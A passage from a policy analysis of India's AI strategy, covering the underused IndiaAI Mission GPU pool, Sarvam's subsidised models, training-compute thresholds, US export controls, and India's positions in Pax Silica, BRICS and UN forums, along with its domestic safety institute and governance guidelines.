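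In March 2026 Jitin Prasada, the junior minister at MeitY, told parliament that the mission had "onboarded" 38,231 GPUs, according to IANS (2026). The scheme also has 1,050 TPUs, Google's AI chips. Outlook Respawn mentions a press figure of about 62,000 GPUs and a target of 100,000 by the end of 2026, but the 62,000 figure covers a broader set of chips around the mission.

An onboarded GPU is not necessarily running, or even installed. According to a letter from the mission to its providers, reported by the Economic Times and repeated by veda.ng, providers had committed 33,099 GPUs, the mission had assigned 12,638 to users, and users were running 7,418, or 22% of those committed. MeitY has not published these numbers, but telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) also puts use at a fifth. It blames slow installation, slow allocation and users who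 cannot afford even the subsidised price. Outlook Respawn reports that founders also complain about eligibility rules, uncertain renewals and a seven-day limit on some leases.

Government bodies had 78 of the 190 projects the mission had approved by March, more than any other type of user. By August there were 237 projects with 9.318 million GPU-hours between them, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The whole pool could supply that many hours in about ten days. The GPU-hour total probably leaves out the companies building large models, because Sarvam's allocation alone is about 18 million hours.

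In October a senior official admitted that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now", according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The government therefore plans to encourage providers to rent chips at commercial rates to customers anywhere in the world. Under new terms for the next 10,000 GPUs, it will also buy five years of time on them in advance and allocate it as people apply, so the government will bear the cost of idle chips instead of the provider.

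Running 10,000 GPUs around the clock for five years would take 438 million GPU-hours. At about 115 rupees an hour, the average price in the first three rounds, this would cost some 5,000 crore rupees, about half the mission's budget. Long leases usually cost less per hour, so the real figure should be lower. By early February 2026, nearly two years into the programme, the mission had received only 401 crore rupees, 3.9% of its budget.

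So far, a shortage of chips has been less of a problem for the scheme than a shortage of users who are ready and able to use them. This weakens any claim that foreign restrictions are what now holds back Indian AI.

### The models that India has paid for

The mission also chooses companies to build Indian *foundation models*, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. It picked Sarvam first, in April 2025, and a month later added Soket AI, Gnani AI and Gan AI. Soket planned a model with 120 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) for defence, health care and education. Gnani and Gan were to work on speech. By February 2026 the mission had chosen eight more: Avataar AI, BharatGen (a group led by IIT Bombay), Fractal Analytics, Gen Loop, Intellihealth, Shodh AI, Tech Mahindra Maker's Lab and Zenteiq. ANI's August report puts the number of proposals at 20, including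 eight for small language models. The applicants keep the intellectual property.

Four builders had released something by then. Gnani had a speech-to-speech model, BharatGen had a set of multilingual models, and Avataar had a video generator. Sarvam had released two language models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, and an assistant called Indus that runs on the larger one.

Sarvam received by far the most computing power of the first four. IndianStartupNews' *Sarvam AI to receive access to more than 4,000 Nvidia GPUs* reported a grant of 4,096 H100s for six months, and NVIDIA confirms that Sarvam trained on that many. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* puts the bill at 246.71 crore rupees, about $29 million, with a subsidy of 98.68 crore. The bill comes to just under 140 rupees per GPU-hour, close to the winning bids for an H100, so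 the reported figures are consistent.

The subsidy in that account is 40%. But unnamed sources in Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models* said builders of foundation models would pay nothing, and PIB later put the support for Sarvam at ₹246.72 crore, its whole compute bill. In return, the government may take 1–2% of the company, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. At Sarvam's $1.5 billion valuation, that stake would be worth $15–30 million, so the state seems to be partly an investor.

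The two language models are respectable but well behind the frontier. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) gave them 18 and 12 points on its index of general ability, up from 8 for Sarvam's previous model. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* compares the larger one with Claude 4 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in May 2025. Sarvam's model scored 88% on competition mathematics, against Claude's 70%, but fixed only 45% of the bugs in a software test, against Claude's 67%. In Sarvam's own test of Indian languages, it won about 90% of comparisons with other models.

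### How close the public pool comes to a legal threshold

Several laws use a training-compute threshold to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10²⁶. None of these laws bans training above the threshold, but a treaty that capped training compute might borrow one of these numbers.

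Anyone can estimate the most that a group of chips could contribute to one training run. Multiply the number of chips by the peak speed of each, then by the share of that speed that the engineers achieve, and then by the length of the run in seconds. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Large runs typically achieve around 40% of the peak, because chips wait for data and for one another. If Sarvam ran its 4,096 chips for 90 days, the total would be:

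4,096 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵

This is slightly above the European threshold and about an eighth of the American one. Over the full six months, the total would be about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

Sarvam used its chips to train two models rather than for one giant run. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per active parameter per token (a word or piece of a word). Sarvam's larger model uses only about 10 billion of its 105 billion parameters at a time, and it trained on 12 trillion tokens. Its main training run therefore took about 7 × 10²³ calculations, one fourteenth of the European threshold. The smaller model, with 2.4 billion active parameters and 16 trillion tokens, took about 2 × 10²³. Experiments, generating synthetic data and later rounds of training would have used more of the chips' time, and Sarvam may not have kept all the chips busy.

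The same calculation for the whole pool of 38,231 GPUs, treating every chip as an H100, gives 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. In theory, India's public pool could just cross the American threshold.

| Training run or legal line | Calculations (FLOP) | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam's larger model, main training run | 7 × 10²³ | 0.7% |
| European Union threshold | 10²⁵ | 10% |
| Sarvam's 4,096 chips for 90 days | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 13% |
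| California and New York threshold | 10²⁶ | 100% |
| Whole pool for 90 days, every chip an H100 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 120% |
| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025), outside estimate | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500% |

It could not do so in practice. The first round included 12,896 H100s and 1,480 closely related H200s, which together would perform about 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The scheme also has some faster chips, such as Nvidia's B200, but many others are far slower. The price list includes Intel's Gaudi 2, Nvidia's small L4 and Amazon's Inferentia, which is designed to run models, not train them. The chips are also spread over data centres owned by about 15 competing companies. In a large training run, thousands of chips have to exchange results every few seconds, which requires very fast connections inside one building or campus. To give one company the entire pool for three months, the government would also have to displace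 237 projects.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. The hypothetical all-H100 pool would need more than a year to do that many, and Sarvam's larger model took roughly one seven-hundredth as many. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish figures for their largest 2026 models, so an exact comparison with this year's frontier is impossible, but Sarvam says other laboratories train their newest models with "significantly larger clusters and budgets".

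### Which limits would hurt

A cap at 10²⁶ or above would therefore stop none of the models that the IndiaAI Mission has funded. In September, the ministry argued that a country away from the frontier has no reason to slow down. By the same reasoning, India could accept such a cap with almost no effect on its own programme.

A cap at the European level of 10²⁵ operations, however, could affect Sarvam. Running at 40% of their peak, its 4,096 chips would cross that threshold in ten weeks, and the company says it will now train much larger models. India therefore benefits from a high cap and a say over any later change to it. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so the governments in charge might want to lower the cap every few years. Even a cap that starts well above anything in Bangalore could then cover the model after Sarvam's next one.

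How an agreement counts compute also matters. Many Indian companies adapt open-weight models from abroad, which takes very little compute. If an agreement also counted the compute used to train the original model, a ten-person start-up that taught a large Chinese model to answer questions in Tamil could count as a frontier developer. Indian negotiators would want a rule that counted only the start-up's own training, but drafters would then have to stop a large laboratory from splitting one training run between several companies.

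Limits on open weights would hurt India more. Sarvam based its previous model on one from the French company Mistral. Even for the models it trained from scratch, it used open models to discard practice problems that were too easy or too hard. It also now rents out access to Chinese open models. A ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models would leave existing models in circulation, so Indian developers would fall behind gradually as the best downloadable model aged. The harm would be small if the ban covered only models that could, for example, help someone make a pathogen, and large if it covered every model above a certain size.

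Limits on chip sales would affect the whole programme, from government departments to BharatGen. About four-fifths of the pool is idle, so halting sales for a few months would do much less damage than one would expect from the total number of GPUs. A halt of several years would leave India with obsolete hardware and also affect the private data centres that serve Indian users of foreign models.

Even a cap that India could easily accept might bring paperwork. Inspectors would need to know who was using any cluster big enough to exceed it, and the cluster that trained Sarvam's models might qualify. Its owner, Yotta, would then have to report who its customers were, even though no Indian company was close to the cap.

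### What American rules do to India

India has already faced a limit imposed through chip sales. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, put countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy freely, while China and other countries under arms embargoes could buy almost nothing. India was in the middle tier, where each country could import roughly 50,000 H100-class chips over three years. That cap would have applied to the whole country, and India's public scheme alone now includes 38,231 GPUs, although many are less powerful than the H100. Small orders did not count towards the cap, and data-centre operators with special approval from Washington could have exceeded it.

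The rule shows how a measure aimed at China can limit how many chips India can buy. American officials worried that Chinese companies would obtain chips through third countries, and a quota was a simple way to reduce this. But the quota would also have limited Indian hospitals and universities with no connection to China.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally repeal it for another 18 months, which left exporters unsure which parts still applied. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the American law firm Morrison Foerster, a regulation that took effect on 19 November 2026 removes most of the old rule, including its controls on model weights. The new regulation does not put a new cap on India.

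It does add licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the chips might be diverted to China. India is not among the five, but Singapore is, even though it joined Pax Silica before India did. India's membership is therefore a weak guarantee, and Krishnan had good reason to ask for assurances.

The November regulation could affect India in another way. Exporters now need a licence, wherever the buyer is, if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", an American measure of chip speed, or about 760 H100s. In April 2025 Yotta alone had 9,216 GPUs assigned to work under the mission. It would exceed the threshold if it rented a tenth as many H100s to a Chinese company.

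Five weeks earlier, Indian officials were discussing letting the mission's providers sell to anyone in the world. The providers can still sell to customers in Europe, Africa or the Gulf, but Washington now has a say in how Indian companies use chips in India to serve large Chinese customers. The rule also applies when a data centre changes its customers after the chips have arrived. An Indian cloud company with Chinese customers would face a modern version of the American conditions that the weather service accepted on the use of its Cray in the 1980s.

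### Independence, or a longer dependence?

Supporters of the subsidy can argue that it builds skills and gives India a model it can keep. Sarvam's engineers have carried out every stage of training themselves, from collecting data to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. They also wrote a tokeniser, the program that cuts text into pieces. It handles all 22 official languages efficiently, which makes answers in Odia or Santali cheaper. The weights are free to download, including from a government website. If a foreign company or government cut off access to a model such as Claude, Indian ministries could still run Sarvam's weaker model on chips in India.

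However, owning chips secures only the ones India already has. Sahdev argues that a GPU is outdated within a few years and close to scrap after about eight, and that India makes none. News On AIR's *Total of 190 projects have been approved under India AI Mission* (2026) reports that Prasada, in the same parliamentary reply that gave the size of the pool, noted that GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country". By August 2026 the government had approved 12 semiconductor projects and three had begun commercial production, but none of the 12 can make a leading AI chip. Buying from Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google protects India against trouble at one supplier, but not against action by the US government, since all five are American.

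Nvidia is in a particularly strong position. It says the scheme includes tens of thousands of its GPUs, and Sarvam trained its models with Nvidia's networking equipment and software. Nvidia has since led a $74 million investment in Sarvam, according to Entrepreneur India's *NVIDIA Leads USD 74 Million Investment in Sarvam AI*. Indian taxpayers are therefore helping a start-up that Nvidia partly owns to rent Nvidia's chips. This gives Nvidia a reason to lobby in Washington against restrictions on India. But the more code Sarvam tunes for Nvidia's hardware, the more it would cost to switch to another company's.

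Sahdev would spend the money on Indian-language data instead. He argues that chip makers will keep cutting the cost of computing whether or not India pays them, and that India's real advantage is its languages. This argument holds up as long as India can buy chips freely. It is less convincing as a defence against export controls, because falling prices don't help a country that isn't allowed to buy. But data would have more lasting value, since no foreign government can restrict India's supply of, for example, recordings of spoken Bhojpuri.

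Cheap access to foreign chips may also discourage the development of Indian ones. When the United States withheld the Cray supercomputer, C-DAC gained a market for its own PARAM machines. An Indian company that designed an AI chip today would have to compete with Nvidia hardware subsidised by its own government. The mission's five-year purchases will also commit some public demand to existing suppliers into the 2030s. The government could reserve part of each purchasing round for Indian designs, but the first ones would probably perform worse and cost more, which would hurt the start-ups using them.

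Joshi considers full sovereignty in AI unrealistic for most countries and prefers what she calls "managed interdependence", in which a country spreads its dependence over several partners and keeps control of what matters most to it. India's scheme partly achieves this for models but has made little difference for chips. Even the Emirati-backed supercomputer will run on American hardware.

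## Choosing among Washington, Shanghai, BRICS and the United Nations

India gets its advanced chips from American companies, and some of its developers rely on open models from China. It also needs the support of other developing countries to win a larger say in the rules for AI. No single group of states can provide all three, so India's diplomats work in several at once, even though progress in one can set them back in another.

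### Washington: chips, tariffs and Pax Silica

Two days after co-chairing the Paris summit in February 2025, Modi met President Donald Trump at the White House. They announced a technology partnership called TRUST, which replaced one that the Biden administration had begun in 2023. In their joint statement, they promised a plan for building American AI infrastructure in India and cooperation on access to processors, and agreed to address the controls needed to protect the technology. India thus accepted in principle that some AI technology needs controls, though these limit who may have it rather than what a company may build.

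Relations between India and the United States worsened in August 2025, when Washington raised tariffs on many Indian goods to 50%, half of it a penalty for buying Russian oil. In December the United States launched Pax Silica without India. The two governments agreed on a trade framework in February 2026, with lower tariffs and a promise to increase trade in GPUs and other data-centre equipment. India joined Pax Silica two weeks later, on 20 February. India's access to chips therefore depends partly on disputes unrelated to AI, such as the one over Russian oil.

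Pax Silica covers the whole AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and frontier models. Its members include Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. They pledge in a non-binding declaration to reduce excessive dependence on any one supplier, protect sensitive technology from governments they distrust and work together against unfair trade practices. China, which refines most of the world's rare earths, is the obvious concern, though the declaration does not name it.

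India could gain investment in its chip and mineral-processing plants and a better chance of being treated as a trusted customer, but the declaration does not entitle it to any chips. Four months after India joined, Krishnan still had to ask Washington for assurances about access to AI models. In return, the United States can expect India to keep Chinese companies away from sensitive equipment. That may be easy for a ministry that already distrusts Chinese hardware, but it is harder for an Indian cloud company with idle GPUs to turn away a Chinese customer willing to rent them.

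Joining Pax Silica also weakens any Indian claim that controls on AI technology are unjust in themselves. The group's technologically advanced members cooperate to keep sensitive goods from a rival, much as the supplier regimes did when India was outside them. Supporters can reply that China has used its control of minerals to pressure other countries, and that spreading production protects everyone else. Even so, the group is closer to containment than anything India accepted at Bletchley or Seoul.

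The members want to build AI faster and more securely, and the declaration sets no limit on the models they may train. On the same day, India and the United States signed a bilateral statement on AI that favours regulation that encourages innovation. If Washington wanted to cap frontier training, the group would be useful for enforcing the cap, since its members make most of the equipment a violator would need. But they would enforce it through chip controls, which are the strongest basis for the containment objection.

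### Shanghai: the organisation India did not join

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and offered to share Chinese experience and products with the Global South. Twenty-nine states founded WAICO in Shanghai a year later. It is meant to help its members cooperate on AI, build their skills and bring their rules and technical standards closer together.

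India is not one of the 29, although most of Li's speech matches India's public position. India also complains about concentration and wants to widen access, and it had just launched its own collections of testing tools and successful projects for poorer countries to use. Disagreement with WAICO's stated aims therefore probably doesn't explain India's absence.

A general refusal to join Chinese-led bodies does not explain it either. India is the second-largest shareholder in the Beijing-based Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China proposed, and has a large vote there. In the Shanghai-based New Development Bank, whose first president was the Indian banker K. V. Kamath, India has an equal vote with the other original BRICS members, who founded it. But India has stayed out of China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme, and has said publicly that one of the programme's main routes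 crosses territory in Kashmir that India claims.

This record suggests that India joins when it gets real power over decisions and no territorial dispute stands in the way. WAICO offers India less of that power. China supplied the idea, the host city and most of the technology that members might share, so India would probably have been a junior partner. India also wants to be the one speaking for the Global South. Two other plausible motives are distrust of Chinese technology, which led India to ban TikTok and dozens of other apps after a deadly border clash in 2020, and a wish not to annoy Washington so soon after joining Pax Silica. All of these are inferences from India's conduct, not official explanations.

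By staying out of WAICO, India avoids supporting a rival's project. But it will have no vote if the members agree on common tests for AI systems or on what developing countries should demand of frontier companies. Indian companies that sell software in those countries might then have to meet standards that Chinese officials helped write. India would also find it harder than China, which is a member, to bring other members into an agreement on frontier AI.

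### BRICS: from Rio to New Delhi

BRICS gives India a seat beside China without Chinese control of the agenda, at least in years when China does not chair the group. The group works by consensus, so India or any other member can block a text it dislikes. Members can also keep close ties to Washington. India and the United Arab Emirates, for example, belong to both BRICS and Pax Silica.

BRICS's fullest text on AI is a statement on AI governance, separate from the main declaration, that its leaders issued at their July 2025 summit in Rio de Janeiro, which Modi attended. The leaders wanted global rules that would reduce the risks of AI and, at the same time, serve every country, especially those in the Global South, while respecting sovereignty and working within national regulations and the UN Charter. TASS's *Global AI governance must address needs of all nations* quotes nearly the same wording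 from the main declaration.

A government that opposed a cap on training could still cite one principle in the Rio statement. According to D'Auria, writing for Brazil's BRICS presidency, the leaders agreed that every country has the right to benefit from, develop and use AI, whatever its stage of development. But that right need not cover every model. The NPT recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and still forbids most of its members to build nuclear weapons. A treaty on frontier AI could similarly protect the right to develop models below a threshold.

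India kept the Rio statement on the BRICS agenda when it took over the chair for 2026. BRICS foreign ministers met in New Delhi in May, and NDTV (2026) reports that they committed their governments to implementing the statement and welcomed India's AI summit. *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* (The Mainstream, 2026) reports that they also called for cooperation to make AI resources more accessible.

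The BRICS leaders adopted their own declaration in New Delhi on 12 September. The Chinese summary published by People's Daily Online, *金砖国家领导人第十八次会晤新德里宣言（摘要）* (2026), has three sentences on AI. The leaders recognised that AI offers great opportunities for growth and sustainable development. They called its use for growth and social welfare essential to a fair and prosperous future, particularly for the Global South. They also praised the World AI Conference in Shanghai for its contribution to international cooperation.

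The summary mentions no risks from AI, and Xinhua's *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026) highlights only AI's "immense opportunities". But MK writes in The Pioneer that the leaders did recognise risks, so the omission may reflect what Chinese state media wanted to emphasise. MK complains that the declaration contains no limits, and the summary also lists none.

The praise for Shanghai is more surprising. Li had proposed WAICO at that conference, and India, as chair, could have kept the sentence out. Instead, it gave China credit for the conference but stayed out of WAICO. India may have thought this a small concession, since it needed China's agreement on the declaration. In May, the foreign ministers had given India's own summit a similar welcome.

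India also had more urgent disagreements to settle. The Pioneer's *BRICS adopts New Delhi Declaration as Modi seeks stronger Global South role* (2026) reports that negotiators had to bridge differences between Iran and the United Arab Emirates over the war in West Asia before the leaders could adopt anything. A limit on frontier AI would have needed the consent of China, whose companies build many of the models concerned, and of Russia, which opposes a treaty mandate even on autonomous weapons. The absence of a limit is therefore weak evidence of what India itself would accept, although India did not win one in the year when it had the most influence over the group.

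### What the declaration treats as a pretext

In the full Chinese text, published by The Beijing News as *金砖国家领导人第十八次会晤新德里宣言（全文）* (2026), BRICS leaders warn of trade protectionism disguised as environmental protection. According to the summary, they also object to carbon border taxes that break international law. These taxes charge importers for the emissions released in making certain goods. India has long opposed the European Union's version, which affects Indian steel exports.

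This is the containment objection applied to climate policy, the argument that rich countries industrialised first and now impose rules that make it more expensive for others to catch up. In the summary's sentences on AI, the leaders do not extend this argument to AI safety, though they could easily have done so. The membership was sympathetic, and a call for slower frontier development from the head of Anthropic was in the news.

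They come closer in a paragraph on sanctions, where they condemn unilateral coercive measures that violate international law and say these harm the right to development and deepen the digital divide. The paragraph does not mention AI or chips. Russia and Iran, both under heavy American sanctions, have their own reasons for wanting it. But a government that lost access to GPUs under an American export control could quote it, even if the control was meant to enforce a cap on dangerous models. The paragraph would apply only if the control was unilateral, so a limit that India and other BRICS members had agreed to would be much harder to attack this way.

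### Modi's "rule shaper" and Xi's open models

Modi opened the summit by saying that the Global South had a front-row place in the world's crises but stood "in the back row of decision making". He said it should become a "rule shaper" instead of remaining a "rule follower". The Pioneer reports that he asked for equal participation in writing international rules for AI, cyberspace, outer space, biotechnology and other critical technologies.

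Modi's demand is about who writes the rules, and he did not say what they should contain. An agreement to halt training above a certain level would satisfy it if India and other developing countries had helped to draft the terms, while even an agreement to remove every limit would fail it if Washington and Beijing had settled the matter between themselves. Chandrasekhar made much the same point at Bletchley in 2023, when he wanted a coalition of nations to shape technology. Modi went further and proposed a ten-point plan for reforming global governance as a whole, including the Security Council and the international financial institutions.

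If India treated a say over AI as part of that larger campaign to redistribute power, much older disputes could delay an agreement on frontier models. India has sought a permanent seat on the Security Council for decades without success. Modi wants BRICS to finish the ten-point plan before its next summit, which China will host in 2027. China supports a larger role for India at the United Nations in general terms, but has never endorsed its bid for a permanent seat.

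At the Rio summit in 2025, Modi also said that supply chains for critical minerals and technology should be secure, and that no country should use them for selfish gain or as a weapon against others. China was probably his main target, because it had restricted exports of rare-earth magnets three months earlier, which hurt Indian carmakers. The principle applies equally to American chips. It applies to a safety test that a company must pass before releasing a model only if a government uses the test to decide which countries get the model.

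In New Delhi, Xi Jinping proposed an open-source AI zone for BRICS, an offer that fits India's complaint about access (Euronews, *China's Xi Jinping proposes BRICS 'open-source AI zone'*, 2026). Jagran's Hindi report, *BRICS को AI का ओपन सोर्स देगा चीन* (2026), describes it as an open-source AI community for members, one of five initiatives Xi announced. Jagran treated the offer as China's answer to Trump's restrictions and noted that India had yet to respond.

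Xi was building on the position BRICS took in Rio, where it backed open-source development and the worldwide sharing of technology, according to Cardoso's *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI* (2025). Modi had asked for open-source systems in Paris, and Sarvam rents out access to Chinese open models, so India can hardly reject the principle. But it may object to a scheme in which China supplies the models and decides which ones to share. The declaration's summary mentions only that the leaders noted a Chinese proposal for a digital cooperation network, and does not list the open-source community among the things they agreed on.

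The practical benefit for India is that an open model keeps working on an Indian server even if its developer changes its mind, which no contract with an American company can guarantee. But this also means the model cannot be withdrawn if it turns out to help people make weapons. Members could limit this risk by testing each model for dangerous capabilities before sharing it and holding back those that failed. India, with its new evaluation network and its secretariat for the Trusted AI Commons, would be well placed to propose such tests. Doing so would give it some influence over a Chinese scheme and make a concrete contribution to safety.

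### The United Nations: a seat for everyone

The United Nations is the only one of these forums that includes nearly every country. In 2024 its General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote, one led by the United States on safe and trustworthy systems and one led by China on building skills and capacity. India could accept both because neither was binding. That September, Modi told a UN summit that technology needed balanced global regulation and that digital governance should leave national sovereignty intact.

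In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for civilian AI. A scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity, assesses the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks but does not prescribe policy. Its members include an Indian, Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the responsible AI centre at IIT Madras. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and others together each year, and first met in Geneva in July 2026.

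India supported this direction while preparing to chair BRICS. In September 2025, it chaired a meeting of the group's foreign ministers in New York. SAnews' *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance* (2025) reports that the ministers called for governance of AI under the United Nations that includes meaningful participation from developing countries and takes account of national policies, sovereignty and equitable access to resources.

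As a universal forum, the United Nations suits India, which is asking for a larger say, and its decisions are hard to dismiss as the work of a few countries. But the United States was one of two countries to vote against appointing the scientific panel, and Kratsios rejected global governance of AI altogether when he spoke in New Delhi. A UN agreement without the country that builds most frontier models would restrain very little. India also has reason to be wary of the General Assembly, where a majority could start negotiations on military AI against India's wishes.

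The Dialogue avoids this difficulty because it cannot adopt binding rules. India can therefore safely press the development claim there. Those who want a cap on frontier training can use the Dialogue to gather support, but another body would have to negotiate the terms.

### One claim for several audiences

India makes the claim that developing countries need access to AI in all these settings, but gives different reasons and leaves different things out.

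| Setting | Request or principle | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
| UN summit, September 2024 (Modi) | Balanced global regulation | Technology should be safe and sovereignty intact |
| BRICS ministers, September 2025 (India presiding) | Governance under the UN; equitable access | Developing countries should take part |
| New Delhi AI summit, February 2026 (text proposed by India) | More affordable AI resources | All humanity should share the benefits |
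| Washington, June 2026 (Krishnan) | Reliable, long-term access to models | India needs to know that services will last |
| BRICS summit, September 2026 (Modi) | Equal part in writing the rules | The Global South suffers from crises it did not get to manage |

India presented itself in Washington as a large customer that wanted a dependable supplier, and in BRICS as a voice for countries excluded from power. It used its mildest language at its own AI summit, where it wanted both the United States and China to sign. The preamble published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, for example, begins with a Sanskrit phrase about the welfare and happiness of all.

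Some of the variation comes from the speakers and the occasions. A prime minister opening a BRICS summit is expected to denounce an unjust world order, but a senior civil servant negotiating over access has no reason to. India also did not write the BRICS ministers' text alone. The wording on concentration is better evidence that the audience matters. India's own AI Governance Guidelines and the Paris statement both oppose the concentration of AI in a few hands, but the declaration that India wanted the United States to sign does not mention concentration.

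Criticism of concentrated AI power returned at BRICS meetings, where the United States was absent. In the Indian National Science Academy's *Joint Statement for the BRICS Science Academies Forum 2026* (2026), issued while India chaired BRICS, the academies said that AI capability "remains concentrated in a few countries and firms" and that this deepened the digital divide. The Indian academy's members do not speak for the foreign ministry. In October, members of BRICS parliaments meeting in New Delhi also backed equitable access to AI for the Global South, according to IANS's *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (2026). India therefore seems to soften its criticism of concentrated power for American audiences without giving it up.

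These differences are ordinary diplomacy, and the requests do not contradict one another. A country can want both a reliable supply of Claude this year and a vote on the rules for its successors. India has neither told BRICS that limits on frontier AI are a plot against development nor assured Washington that it supports them, and only saying both would be a contradiction. In the passages and speeches compared here, India asks for access, sovereignty and a say in the rules, and does not describe restraint as containment. It also proposes no restraint of its own, even in BRICS, which could not have adopted a text without India's consent.

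## Frontier risk at home and the answer to the 2026 calls for a slowdown

India once came close to limiting frontier AI at home, though it has not proposed a limit to other governments. For two weeks in March 2024, companies supposedly needed official permission to offer Indians an untested model. Since then the government has founded a safety institute, published guidelines and promised a consultation on regulation. Its funding and enforcement at home are a useful check on what its diplomats say about safety abroad.

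### The permission rule of March 2024

On 1 March 2024, MeitY told online platforms that they needed the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users an AI model that was unreliable or still being tested. Platforms also had to warn users that the model could be wrong, and report to the ministry within 15 days on the steps they had taken.

The ministry was reacting to a political row, not to a dangerous capability. A week earlier, Google's Gemini had angered the government with its answer to a question about whether Modi was a fascist, and Chandrasekhar, the junior minister, had accused Google of breaking Indian law. A general election was weeks away, and the advisory dealt with bias, unlawful content and election integrity.

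Start-up founders and investors protested at once. A small company might have had to wait for an official to approve each new version of its chatbot. On 4 March Chandrasekhar said the rule applied only to large platforms, and on 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that kept the warnings to users and dropped the requirement for permission.

The ministry had tried to make access to the Indian market depend on testing. Control over that access is the main leverage that a country without frontier developers has over American companies. But the ministry had not designed a test or chosen anyone to carry it out, and its legal power to refuse permission was doubtful. It did not try a rule that covered only the few most capable models and used a published test, though such a rule would have spared nearly all the start-ups that complained.

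### A safety institute inside the IndiaAI Mission

The Carnegie Endowment suggested in August 2024 that India's acceptance of the Seoul ministerial statement showed some political willingness to create a national AI safety institute. Vaishnaw announced one on 30 January 2025, along with the first 18,000 GPUs of the subsidised pool.

The institute has a hub-and-spoke design. According to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), the hub sits inside the IndiaAI Mission, and universities, research bodies and companies join it by taking on projects. The government can, for example, commission a tool for detecting bias from an engineering college instead of building its own laboratory. Britain's institute employs its own specialists, who test frontier models, sometimes before companies release them.

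The Indian design is cheap and spreads skills around the country, but it is poorly suited to the risks ministers described in Seoul. To test whether a model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, evaluators need early access to the model, biologists they can trust with dangerous information, and a secure place to work. A company is unlikely to hand an unreleased model to a changing group of colleges.

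The first eight projects covered ways to generate artificial data, reduce bias, explain decisions, protect privacy and make a model forget data, as well as ways to certify, audit and test AI systems. None was about weapons or models that escape human control. In March 2026 the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described the institute's tools and frameworks as still in development.

Money is one constraint on the institute. The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission's budget ten months before Vaishnaw announced the institute, so the budget has no separate line for it. About 0.2% of the budget, roughly 20 crore rupees ($2.5 million) over five years, is for all safe and trusted AI. The computing bill for Sarvam's models alone was about 12 times as much. Britain gave the taskforce that became its institute an initial £100 million. Computing power is probably a smaller obstacle for the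 Indian institute, since most of the mission's GPUs are idle.

India also seems to have stayed outside the international network of safety institutes. It was not among the ten founding members in November 2024. StudyIQ's *India's voice must resonate in global AI conversations*, an undated guide for exam candidates, says India had not joined, and in February 2026 Kenya's technology envoy still called Kenya the only member from the Global South. Yet in its November 2025 guidelines, the government assumes that India's institute will represent the country in the network.

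The case for joining has become stronger. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the members have renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain now coordinates it. A technical body that compares testing methods would not threaten Indian sovereignty, and it would give Indian evaluators contact with people who have examined frontier models directly, which they can't easily get from the Trusted AI Commons.

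### What "Innovation over Restraint" means

MeitY released the *India AI Governance Guidelines* on 5 November 2025. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras chaired the drafting committee, and Abhishek Singh of MeitY was a member. The guidelines are not legally binding. They rest on seven principles, or sutras, which the committee adapted from a report on AI in finance written for India's central bank. The third is "Innovation over Restraint".

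The committee describes AI-led innovation as a path to national goals such as development, competitiveness and resilience. It says governance should therefore encourage people to adopt AI and help bring about useful innovation, but innovators should act responsibly and aim for the greatest overall benefit while reducing potential harm. It then states the rule: "All other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint."

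Read literally, the principle is a tie-breaker. If a regulator could reduce the same harm equally well in two ways, it should choose the one that lets more people build and use AI. If a model could help somebody make a pathogen, other things are not equal, and the principle does not settle what to do. The committee was advising Indian regulators and companies and did not discuss an international cap on training, so it would be unfair to cite the sentence as India's rejection of one.

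The slogan is easier to repeat than the condition attached to it. The Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, listed "innovation over restraint" among the key takeaways in its summary, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), but gave the condition only in the body of the text. The committee also thought that India's approach could benefit other countries in the Global South. If Indian diplomats promoted the slogan there without its condition, they would be moving towards the containment objection, even if the committee did not intend this.

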